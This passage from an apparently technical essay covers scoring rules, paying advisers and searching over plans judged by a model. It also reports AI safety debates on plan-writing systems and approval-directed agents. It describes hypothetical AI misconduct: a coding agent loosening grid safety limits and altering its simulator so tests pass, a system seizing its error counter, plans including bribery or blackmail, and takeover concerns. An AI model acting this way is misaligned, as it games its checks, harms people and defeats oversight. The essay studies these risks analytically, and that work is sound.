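| False alarms (good candidates rejected) | 40 | 10 |
| Total cost, if a miss costs $c$ times as much as a false alarm | $10c + 40$ | $40c + 10$ |

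Test A has the lower total when $10c + 40 < 40c + 10$, that is, when $c$ is greater than 1. Test B has the lower total when $c$ is below 1. If a bad candidate would poison volunteers in a trial, $c$ might be 5, and the totals are 90 for A and 210 for B. If a later, cheaper test will catch bad candidates anyway, while a rejected good one is lost permanently, $c$ might be one half, and the totals are 45 for A and 30 for B.

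Adding noise to either test doesn't produce the other. A clerk could lower A's catch rate from 90 to 60 percent by ignoring a third of its alarms at random, but would still reject about 27 percent of good candidates, while B rejects only 10 percent. To raise B's catch rate to 90 percent, the clerk would have to reject at random three quarters of the candidates B had cleared, and would then reject 78 percent of all good candidates.

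Blackwell showed that when two tests each have two possible results, one is better for everyone only if the range between its two figures for the chance that a candidate is bad contains the other's range. When A rejects a candidate, the chance that it is bad is 90/130, or 69 percent, and when A clears one, the chance is 10/70, or 14 percent. For B, the figures are 86 and 31 percent. Neither range contains the other, so neither test is better for everyone.

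The company can also ignore its test, so the choice between A and B matters only for some values of $c$. If $c$ is greater than 6, even a candidate that A has cleared is too risky, so the company does best to reject everything whichever test it owns. If $c$ is below 1/6, it does best to accept everything. Test A is therefore strictly better when $c$ is between 1 and 6, and B when $c$ is between 1/6 and 1.

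Rankings that hold for every user become rarer still when there are more than two possible states. Blackwell gave an example that we can apply to harmful, mediocre and excellent drugs. One test clears none of the harmful drugs, half of the mediocre ones and all of the excellent ones. Another clears 25, 51 and 75 percent, respectively. The first test looks far better, but it isn't better for every user, as it would be if the second cleared exactly 50 percent of the mediocre drugs. If the three kinds are equally common and a user only wants to know whether a drug is mediocre, the first test is useless, because it clears half of the mediocre drugs and half of the others taken together. The second is very slightly informative. Few real users have such a concern, so the example is more useful for showing how strict it is to require that a test be better for every user than for choosing between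 tests.

### Accuracy measures as weightings over decisions

Tests A and B each classify 150 of the 200 candidates correctly, so they tie on percentage correct. But percentage correct counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to setting $c$ at 1. The more careful measures that statisticians use for probabilities also build in a weighting of the two errors, though less visibly.

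Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance of rain. The judge counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, while stating 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.3, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the judge squares the distance, as in the Brier score, stating 1 still has an expected penalty of 0.3, but stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, which is lower than for any other stated probability.

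A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters always expect their best score from stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if they expect a worse score from stating anything else. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the log score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) shows how badly an improper rule can go wrong. Suppose a ball will be drawn at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball, and the rule adds up the distances between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for the colour drawn and 0 for the others. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of 0 has a total error of 1, while a person who sensibly gives each a probability of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3.

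There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. Leonard Savage in 1971 and Mark Schervish in 1989 found what they have in common, and Schervish's version makes the connection with decisions explicit. Imagine a user who will act (carry an umbrella, reject a drug) if the forecast probability is above some threshold $t$. This is the right policy for someone who loses $t$ by acting needlessly and $1-t$ by failing to act when they should have. A user for whom a miss costs $c$ times a false alarm has the threshold $t = 1/(1+c)$. Now imagine a whole population of users with different thresholds, and let $w(t)$ be the weight that the judge gives to those with threshold $t$. If the forecaster states the probability $x$, the total loss is

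$$\int_x^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if the event happens, and } \ \int_0^x t\,w(t)\,dt \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

If the event happens, users with thresholds above $x$ wrongly failed to act, and if it doesn't, users with thresholds below $x$ acted unnecessarily. Schervish proved that, apart from some technical conditions and added constants, every proper scoring rule has this form for some weighting $w$, and every such weighting gives a proper rule.

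Equal weights of 2 at every threshold give $(1-x)^2$ and $x^2$, which is the Brier score. Weights of $1/(t(1-t))$ give $-\ln x$ and $-\ln(1-x)$, which is the log score. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) contains a short proof for smooth rules. If a forecaster believes $t$ and states $t$, small changes to the statement must not change the expected penalty. The slopes of the two penalties at $t$ must therefore balance in the ratio $1-t$ to $t$, so a single function $w$ determines both. Savage's version starts from the score that an honest forecaster expects, which is a convex (upward-curving) function of the forecaster's belief. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the weight at each threshold is how sharply Savage's function curves there.

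Conversely, *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) and *Informational Substitutes* (2017) show how to turn virtually any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. The judge takes the stated probabilities, works out the best decision for someone who believes them, and gives the forecaster whatever that decision would have earned. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, because the judge is deciding on the forecaster's behalf.

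The choice of weights can change which source scores better. The log score heavily weights thresholds near 0 and 1, so it severely penalizes errors about very unlikely events. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes a description of this weighting as a value judgment that calling a very improbable event impossible is "an unforgivable sin". *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that, because of this difference in weighting, the Brier score can rank methods of combining forecasts differently from the log score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers AI agents that estimate their own chance of completing a task, and includes a weighting that counts thresholds below one half more heavily. This weighting penalizes agents that are confident of success and then fail, since overconfidence can delay a human from taking over.

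A user of test A states a 69 percent chance that a candidate is bad if the test rejects it and 14 percent if the test clears it. A user of test B states 86 percent if the test rejects it and 31 percent if the test clears it. The table gives the average improvement over stating 50 percent every time for both drug tests under all three weightings. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Weighting | Test A | Test B |
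|---|---|---|
| Brier score (all thresholds equal) | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Log score (more weight near 0 and 1) | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| More weight on low thresholds, $w(t) = 20t(1-t)^3$ | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The first two rules give the tests equal scores because they treat the two kinds of error symmetrically. The last rule favours A because it gives more weight to users with low thresholds, who most fear a miss and so reject a candidate on slight suspicion. Reversing that weighting would favour B by the same margin.

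People sometimes use a weighting without knowing it. Medical researchers often report how well a model separates sick from healthy patients by the area under its ROC curve, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. This definition doesn't mention costs, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes a result by the statistician David Hand that, for a model whose probabilities are accurate on average, the area is equivalent to averaging over a particular, undesirable set of costs.

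Alexander Pruss (2025) connects these results to Blackwell's by showing that one source is at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule exactly when it is at least as good in Blackwell's sense. All reasonable measures of accuracy therefore rank two sources the same way when one is a degraded copy of the other. If neither is a degraded copy, each source scores better than the other on some measure.

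Philosophers disagree about what this means for accuracy itself. Levinstein argues that a rational person's scoring rule represents the decisions they expect to face. Others hold that accuracy is valuable for its own sake, and many choose the Brier score for reasons unrelated to decisions. Levinstein doesn't claim to refute them, and the theorem doesn't refute them either. Someone can adopt the Brier score because it is simple and symmetrical, without thinking about users. But they will still rank forecasts exactly as they would for a particular mix of users, and people who rely on the ranking for other purposes may choose the wrong forecast.

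Even so, scoring a forecast for accuracy is very different from scoring it by its actual consequences. A judge can compute the Brier score from the forecast and the weather, without knowing whether anybody carried an umbrella. The forecast's uses matter only when someone chooses the weights, much as a committee considers people's lives when it writes a fire code.

### Predictions for users with unknown aims

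If every measure of accuracy favours some uses, a forecaster might try to do well on all the measures at once. Computer scientists have shown that this is possible to a surprising extent.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *omnipredictor*, a single model that works for a whole family of loss functions (formulas for how bad each error is). Engineers normally train a model to minimize one loss function, and a different loss function can require a different model. With an omnipredictor, each user makes a simple adjustment to the predicted probability to suit their own loss function, and the result is about as good as the best model from some comparison class that engineers could have trained for that user. The construction uses a condition called multicalibration. For example, if a model predicts illness, about 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent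 risk must fall ill, both overall and within each of many overlapping groups, such as smokers or women over 60.

*U-calibration* (2023), by Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, is about forecasts made in sequence, such as a daily chance of rain. They measured each user's regret, which is how much worse the user did by trusting the forecasts than by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. A forecaster who optimizes only one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low regret for every user. They therefore defined a forecaster's U-calibration error as the highest regret under any proper scoring rule whose scores stay within fixed bounds. Their method keeps this error from growing faster than the square root of the number of forecasts, which is the best rate a forecaster can get for a single rule.

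This is the strongest argument for a definition of quality that doesn't depend on any particular use. A judge can require low U-calibration error without knowing who will use the forecasts. The definition still refers to uses, but it covers all of them at once, so the judge doesn't have to choose among them.

These methods have two limits that matter for other deliverables. First, they make the most of the available information but don't add any, so an omnipredictor given only the results of test A can't help a user who needs the results of test B. Second, somebody has to choose in advance which event to forecast. Perfect probabilities that a firm will be profitable are useful to investors with any attitude to risk, but they don't help a regulator judge whether the firm will pollute a river. A business plan affects so many things that it would be hard to list them all, let alone forecast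 them.

### From forecasts to recommendations

A plan also differs from a forecast because someone may follow it. A weather forecaster doesn't affect whether it rains, but an adviser who recommends a plan helps determine which outcome the judge will see, so the guarantee that proper scoring rules provide no longer holds.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. Earlier experts have put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. The company will choose whichever investment looks more likely to profit. It will then pay the last expert for improving on the earlier forecast for that investment, as measured by a form of the Brier score.

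If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. Suppose the expert tells the truth about solar but claims that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company misses a better investment, but the expert faces no penalty for the lie because nobody will ever find out how wind would have done.

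Chen and colleagues show that the company can restore honesty if it chooses at random and gives every option some chance. But the company must then sometimes take an option it believes is worse. A drug company, for example, would have to run a few trials of candidates it expects to fail.

Craig Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied a different reason to mislead, a private stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a weekend ceremony in a park if the forecaster says rain is unlikely and in a banquet hall if it is likely, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The decision doesn't affect the weather, and the mayor can fix the problem by adding a payment that offsets the forecaster's private gain, so that the total works like a proper scoring rule. The mayor must know the size of that gain to offset it exactly. If the mayor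 knows it only roughly, Boutilier can still bound how far the forecaster will misreport and how much harm this will do.

### Paying the adviser in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out every payment scheme that gives an expert no reason to recommend anything but the best action. In their setting, the expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the person seeking advice, called the principal, always follows the recommendation. The principal has a utility function over outcomes, which we can take to be the firm's profit. The payment can depend only on the prediction and what then happened, not on what another action would have led to.

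One of their examples shows what goes wrong if the principal pays for accuracy alone. Suppose annual profit can be \$0, \$4 million, \$8 million or \$12 million (the amounts are illustrative). Launching a new product makes all four outcomes equally likely, while closing the division makes a profit of \$0 certain. The principal pays the expert by the positive form of the Brier score, which is twice the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities.

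| Recommendation | Average profit | Expected pay for accuracy | Expected pay from a 1 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the product | \$6 million | $2 \times \frac{1}{4} - 4 \times \frac{1}{16} = 0.25$ | \$60,000 |
| Close the division | \$0 | $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$ | \$0 |

The expert does best in both rows by forecasting honestly, so the rule works as a test of forecasts. But the expert earns four times as much by recommending that the firm close the division as by recommending the launch, because the result of closing it is easy to predict. With a 1 percent share of the profits, the expert prefers the launch.

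Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the payment must be affine in the principal's utility. This means that it must consist of a fixed amount plus a multiple of the utility, where the multiple is never negative. If $\hat\mu$ is the average utility that the expert predicts and $y$ is the utility that the principal actually gets, the payment in the simplest version of their setting is

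$$s(\hat\mu, y) = f(\hat\mu)\,y + g(\hat\mu), \qquad f(\hat\mu) \geq 0.$$

To see roughly why, suppose two actions have the same average profit, but the expert expects to earn more by recommending the second. If the first action became very slightly more profitable, it would be the better choice, but the expert would still recommend the second. To prevent this, the expert's expected pay must depend only on average profit, which happens only if pay rises or falls in a straight line with profit.

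The principal can still reward some accuracy. One such scheme pays $\hat\mu y - \hat\mu^2/2$ for a forecast $\hat\mu$ and an actual profit $y$. If the expert expects the launch to make 6 (in millions), predicting 6 gives an expected payment of $36 - 18 = 18$, while predicting either 4 or 8 gives 16. This works like a sale of shares at a rising price. The expert buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, and the principal can infer from the number bought what the expert thinks the project will earn. An honest expert's expected payment is $\mu^2/2$, where $\mu$ is the true average profit. This payment rises with the average profit, so the expert also has a reason to recommend the best action.

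The principal can learn only the outcome's average utility in this way. No scheme that protects the recommendation can also give the expert a positive reason to reveal whether the \$6 million is nearly certain or a gamble between nothing and \$12 million. If the principal cares about that difference, the utility function has to reflect it from the start. The principal can still safely pay for accuracy about facts that the recommendation can't affect. For example, a principal who is about to receive a private market survey can pay the expert by the ordinary Brier score for predicting its results. When there are several experts, the principal must also not let any of them bet against the project, since they would then profit from its failure.

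### Trained models and interested experts

The theorem assumes that the principal wants good outcomes, so it can't show that a recommendation's quality has to be defined by its consequences. It does show that such a principal can't treat accurate predictions as a substitute for good outcomes. In this setting, an expert who has any positive incentive to give the best advice also has a financial stake in how the world turns out.

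That stake is harmless in the model because the expert can only submit a report. Outside the model, a shareholder also gains from bribing an official or hiding a loss until the shares have paid out. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that looked for payment rules that encourage only helpful actions when experts can affect the outcome themselves.

The principal in the theorem also has no independent way to judge the advice. If the principal had a reliable model of the firm and its market, they could calculate $E_M[U(w) \mid \text{someone uses } y]$ for a recommendation $y$ and pay based on that value before anyone carried out the recommendation. The result about shares wouldn't apply, because the payment wouldn't depend on observed profits.

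A flat fee also satisfies the theorem. An expert who earns the same whatever happens has no financial reason to give either good or bad advice. Many doctors and consultants work on roughly these terms, and their clients rely on training, conscience and the threat of a negligence claim. The theorem implies that payment can motivate an expert to give the best advice only if it gives the expert a stake in the result. It doesn't rule out good advice from experts who have no such stake.

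Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem assumes an expert who already wants to earn as much as possible. An AI model in training doesn't start with that goal, and the theorem doesn't show that it will acquire it.

The arithmetic of the example still applies to selection pressure, which doesn't depend on the model's goals. Suppose engineers follow a model's recommendations, observe the outcomes, and reward only the accuracy of its predictions. Closing the division then scores 1 and launching the product scores 0.25, so training will tend to favor recommendations with predictable results. Training on a fixed dataset, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would remove this particular pressure.

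## Searching for work that a judge predicts will succeed

An investor with a good model of a firm and its market can score a business plan before anyone carries it out. A computer can apply the same model to thousands of plans and keep the one with the highest score. This avoids the trouble with paying advisers by results, because nobody has to wait for profits. But every score depends on a forecast of the world, and some researchers argue that such a search still optimizes the world.

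### One formula and three claims

The search chooses

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; E_M[U(w) \mid \text{someone uses } y].$$

$Y$ is the set of deliverables that the search can reach, and "arg max" means the member of that set with the highest score. As before, $M$ is the judge's model and $U(w)$ is the value of outcome $w$. Using a plan means following it.

Chess programs have used versions of this formula for decades. Their $Y$ contains the legal moves, their $M$ contains the rules and a way to estimate who is winning, and their $U$ is highest for a win. A search for business plans has the same form, but its $Y$ may contain anything a person could write down, and its $M$ has to cover customers, officials and courts.

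When people say that world-directed optimization "returns" in such a search, they may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Does it follow from the formula? | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The search selects the plan's content to steer the world | Yes, for the world as the judge models it | To steer the real world, the model must be roughly right and someone must follow the plan |
| The system would take other steps to bring the effects about | No | The system can act in other ways, and it chooses those actions for their effects too |
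| Training rewards real effects | No | Real results reach the scores, for example because engineers update the judge's model with them |

Suppose bribing a planning official would raise a firm's predicted profit by more than the likely fines would lower it. If $U$ counts only profit, a plan that includes the bribe outranks the same plan without it. This ranking is enough to put the bribe in the winning plan, even if the program has no desire for profit.

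The score also depends heavily on how the judge assumes the plan will be used. If $M$ assumes that the firm will follow every step to the end, a clause that makes the plan hard to abandon adds nothing to its score. But if $M$ assumes only that the firm will start, and predicts that owners often lose patience, a plan that ties the owner into long contracts will score higher.

The formula only compares plans with other plans, so it doesn't score actions such as phoning the owner to urge them to adopt the plan or breaking into a rival's computers. A program that evaluates the formula and prints the highest-scoring plan does neither, but a trained model might if training had given it a general aim of making firms profitable instead of a skill at writing plans. As long as the model can only write, it would get the same scores with either the aim or the skill.

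The plans' real effects also don't enter the training signal, because the judge can score every plan on an isolated computer before any plan leaves it. This changes if engineers refit $M$ each month to the results that firms report. If a plan leads some firms to overstate their profits, the refitted model will overrate similar plans, and the next round of training will strengthen whatever produced them.

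### Whether the danger lies in the search

Yudkowsky thinks the content of the plans is dangerous enough by itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had summarized a debate between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo, who had suggested building systems that state plans without executing them. In an email discussion with Shah in November 2021, Yudkowsky replied that this is no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough for humans to save the world with them. Plans too weak to have such consequences would be safe, but the AI would then make no strategic difference.

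Raymond Arnold's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives a fuller version of the argument as a dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, which Arnold calls a fictionalized paraphrase of a real conversation. Wentworth asks Arnold to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most possible plans fail. Most of those that work involve acquiring resources and power, since these help with almost any hard task. Human values are complicated, and far more ways of acquiring resources violate them than respect them. So most of the plans at the top of the list are harmful, even though nobody has chosen or carried out any of them.

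Arnold doubts that people reading the plans could always recognize and reject the bad ones, and adds that they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million working plans is harmless. A sample of 100 would then have a 0.01 percent chance of containing a harmless plan. Readers who mistakenly approved only 1 percent of the harmful plans would still approve about 10,000 of them for every harmless plan they found.

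The count assumes that the search is equally likely to find any working plan. A language model trained on human writing mostly produces the kinds of plan that people write, and people's plans for cancer look more like grant applications than schemes to seize a country. Arnold considers training a system to produce only plans that seem reasonable, but isn't sure whether this would help, because it might produce harmful plans that look harmless.

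Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a Shakespeare-level poem
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure each time. Ngo said that it clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Something other than the structure must therefore decide the cases in between, and the dialogue doesn't specify what. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but a judge can score a proof on sight, so that success is little evidence about founding companies.

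One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a company is hard and closely tied to the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that.

Another commenter showed that even in chess, the search is safe only if it is restricted. Asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster, an oracle might advise the user to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realize that the user knows about an affair there, and lose on purpose. An ordinary chess program could not produce this plan, because its $Y$ contains only moves and its $M$ contains only the board. Nobody knows how to restrict a search for business plans in this way without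 excluding most of the useful ones.

Ngo mainly asked how "agentic" the first AI able to do a given task would be, meaning roughly how good it would be at gaining power compared with its other abilities. Evolution pushed humans hard towards pursuing goals and only incidentally towards mathematics, so a machine might surpass us at science while being much worse at taking over. Ngo accepted that this hope fails once a system is capable enough to take over easily, even if that is not its strength. By Ngo's account, Yudkowsky considers intelligence and agency too closely linked for the gap to be useful.

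Shah took a position between them, arguing that systems that only state plans don't solve the problem but do raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal, because a fatal plan must be too complicated for the people carrying it out to see where it leads. This is a better reading of the formula than either extreme, because the search does select for effects, but how much harm follows depends partly on what readers can understand. A board can at least argue about a ten-page business plan, while Yudkowsky's example of a plan beyond anyone's understanding is megabytes of instructions for machines that place trillions of atoms.

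### Selecting plans for properties other than outcomes

In the 2021 debate, Ngo also suggested systems that aim at properties of the plan. Shah's examples were deference to a human user and corrigibility (accepting correction). Shah's summary said these systems would aim at properties instead of outcomes, and Ngo corrected this to properties "that aren't just about outcomes in the world". The correction matters because a plan chosen without any regard to outcomes would probably be useless.

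We can add such a property to the formula by letting the search consider only plans that pass a test, such as requiring every step to be legal and reversible and the owner to be able to stop the plan at any time. The search still picks the plan with the best predicted effects among those that pass. The test removes the bribe if the judge recognizes it as a bribe, but if a "consultancy fee" to the official's brother passes, the search may choose that instead. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky accepts that systems with such aims are possible but expects them to be hard to build, because these aims tend to weaken the reasoning that makes plans effective.

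Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed going further and dropping the outcome from the agent's objective. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. (Arbital was a website for explanations of AI alignment and other technical subjects.) For each action $a$ that is open to Arthur, let $R(a)$ be the rating that Hugh would give it after considering it at length. Arthur estimates these ratings and takes the action

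$$a^* = \arg\max_a E[R(a)].$$

Outcomes can still affect Arthur's choice through Hugh's ratings. Suppose Hugh rates each action by how many berries he expects it to produce. If he expects seizing a neighbour's land to produce the most, Arthur seizes the land. The procedure is then the original formula with Hugh's beliefs as $M$ and berries as $U$.

But a real overseer would probably object to the theft, and this is the main argument for approval. An automatic berry counter gives the same reward however Arthur got the berries. Hugh sees the proposed action and can mark it down for reasons that nobody thought to write into a reward. A small error in an outcome measure can make an extreme action score best, but with approval, Arthur would take that action only if Hugh approved of it.

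The drawback is that Hugh must do the forecasting. If Arthur emails a customer, Hugh has to judge the email before the customer replies, whereas a system that learns from later rewards can wait for the reply. Arthur also can't benefit from a clever strategy whose merits Hugh fails to see, unless Hugh has help from other AI systems. Researchers have since run training experiments on this trade-off.

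The size of the action also matters, because a ten-year business plan leaves plenty of room for a scheme to take control, while a single email leaves little. If Arthur handed over such a plan as one action, Hugh would have to judge all of it in advance and would face the same problem as the investor. Hugh could still watch the plan unfold and stop it, though.

Christiano reported an objection from Yudkowsky in a comment on Arbital. A system that learns to predict human approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, under some notion of utility it has inferred. It might then apply this rule in a new situation and kill its users. The objection supplies the formula's missing premise, an account of how training on ratings could produce a system that pursues outcomes by any available means. Whether the objection holds depends on which rule a system learns when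 several fit its training data, and the definition of approval doesn't determine that.

### Predicted profits and actual profits

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman draw a distinction similar to the one between scoring work on sight and scoring it by its actual results. Engineers and artists make products, such as software or a bridge design, that people can evaluate on their own merits. Company leaders set strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until someone carries them out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful for products, because the world is too chaotic for very elaborate long-term strategies to be worthwhile.

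Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something people can measure, as in "sell at a loss to gain market share". The chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, so the board must trust it blindly. But the adviser's recommendation is good only if selling at a loss would gain market share, just as a bridge design is good only if the bridge would stand. So "own merits", as Barak and Edelman use the phrase, include predicted effects, at least those a reader can follow and check.

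Edelman, who posts as benedelman, discussed this case with a commenter named Sam Marks under the essay (*All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*). Marks had described a system whose goal was to write plans that would maximize long-term profit, and had called this a short-term goal. Edelman objected that long-term results determine whether the system succeeds. Marks answered that writing down a plan is a task the system finishes now, and that engineers could train it on predictions people had made.

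Edelman then restated the idea as a reward that depends on predicted rather than actual long-term consequences. Edelman called this an interesting middle ground but thought it was closer to a long-term agent. If disempowering people would predictably raise profits, an accurate model would predict the increase, and the system's plans would include disempowering people.

Marks replied with the different example of a system trained to imitate plans written by people and labeled for quality. He assumed that the system could do more than write text, such as search the internet and contact experts. Its training rewards it only for predicting the text well, but Marks supposed that it had instead learned the goal of lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its current error. It would have no reason to write manipulative plans, because their effects would come too late to lower that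 number. But if it gained enough power by ordinary means, it might seize the computer and set the number to zero.

Edelman and Marks were describing different dangers. Edelman's is in the content of the plans, and it follows from the formula whenever $M$ is accurate and $U$ leaves out something important. Marks was concerned with actions outside the plans, caused by an accident of training that could affect a system with any objective, including a system that people score only by looking at its work. Marks's second system also aims to write plans about as good as a human expert's rather than to find the plan with the highest predicted profit, so it is much less likely to find the extreme plans that worried Edelman.

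### The best of 1,000 proposals

So far we have assumed that the judge's predictions are accurate. When they aren't, the search selects for plans the judge overrates as well as for good plans, and we can calculate how much of the winning plan's score is due to the judge's error.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score for each proposal is its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring proposal scores about $3.24 \times 1.41 = 4.6$ on average.

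True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner is really worth about 2.3. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, its variance is 4 and the total is 5. The winner then scores about 7.2, but only a fifth of that, or 1.4, is real. In general, if $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the winner's average true value is

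$$\frac{m_N\,\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors.

| Number of proposals | Score, error 1 | True value, error 1 | Score, error 2 | True value, error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

The less accurate judge gives its winner a much higher score, even though that winner is worth less. Someone who compared the two searches by their winning scores would pick the one that found the worse work.

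A judge who knew the size of the errors could correct for them. With an error of 1, halving every score makes the winner's score match its true value on average. This improves the forecast, but the same proposal still wins. A correction changes the choice only if the judge knows that some scores are less reliable than others and marks those down more, for example the scores of plans unlike any that firms have tried.

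More searching helps in every row of the table, because large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. With other kinds of error, more searching can make the result worse. Suppose the judge's ordinary error is 1, but one proposal in 1,000 also contains a passage that leads the judge to add 10 points by mistake. The proposal the judge rates highest out of 100 is then worth about 1.6 on average. The highest-rated out of 1,000 is worth only about 1.0, because it usually contains the passage. A comment on Arbital describes a related form of this "winner's curse", in which real quality has an upper limit but errors don't, so the candidates that look most promising in a large enough sample are the ones with the largest errors.

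### When an imperfect goal leads to catastrophe

The judge can also be wrong about what to value. People often measure something simpler than what they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. A judge could predict test scores perfectly and still choose a bad plan for a school.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when this kind of mistake becomes disastrous. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcome. The designer's true preferences are a function $r^*$, which gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent maximizes an imperfect substitute $\hat r$ and chooses its policy with full knowledge of how the world will respond. This setup matches the formula for $y^*$ with a perfect $M$ and a faulty $U$, provided people carry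 out the winning plan to the end.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is to minimize power cuts while passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of power cuts, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers can forbid this trick once they know about it, but they can't list every such trick in advance.

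Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might make the world unrecognizable. Let $V_0$ be the value of the best policy that uses no knowledge of the world or of the designer's preferences. Let $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true value when a capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to those preferences. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

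Their main theorem gives the least information about $r^*$ that $\hat r$ must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right).$$

$D$ measures the difference between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two numbers in the brackets. It grows as the second number approaches zero, which happens when nearly all outcomes are worthless. Each outcome has a figure for the agent's best chance of bringing it about, averaged over the possible worlds, and $p$ is the highest of these figures. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer has to identify about a million acceptable outcomes, because the agent will be unable to reach most of them.

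The theorem requires that the agent know the true environment, that the designer's preferences be independent of which outcomes the agent can reach, and that the values of different outcomes be independent of one another. Under the last condition, an agent that learns one blackout is terrible can infer nothing about a blackout a minute longer. Real preferences aren't like that, and systems that learn from human judgments depend on similar cases having similar values.

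A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, but the values of different cells are still independent. The bound has the same form, except that $p$ now refers to cells. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ could still be tiny, but their calculation assumes that the outcomes within a cell are all equally attainable. If a cell is as broad as "the grid works and nobody is hurt", a capable agent can almost certainly reach some outcome in it, so $p$ is close to 1 and the bound requires very little.

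The size of the bound also depends on how rare good outcomes are. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes. That is less than many training datasets contain. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. The theorem therefore describes how competence turns a faulty goal into a disaster, but it doesn't show that realistic goals are faulty enough for this to happen.

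It also covers only fixed objectives that score outcomes. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that keeps learning what people want, which the paper suggests as a remedy, or Marks's imitator, whose training scores the text of its plans.

### Whether a limited model keeps the search safe

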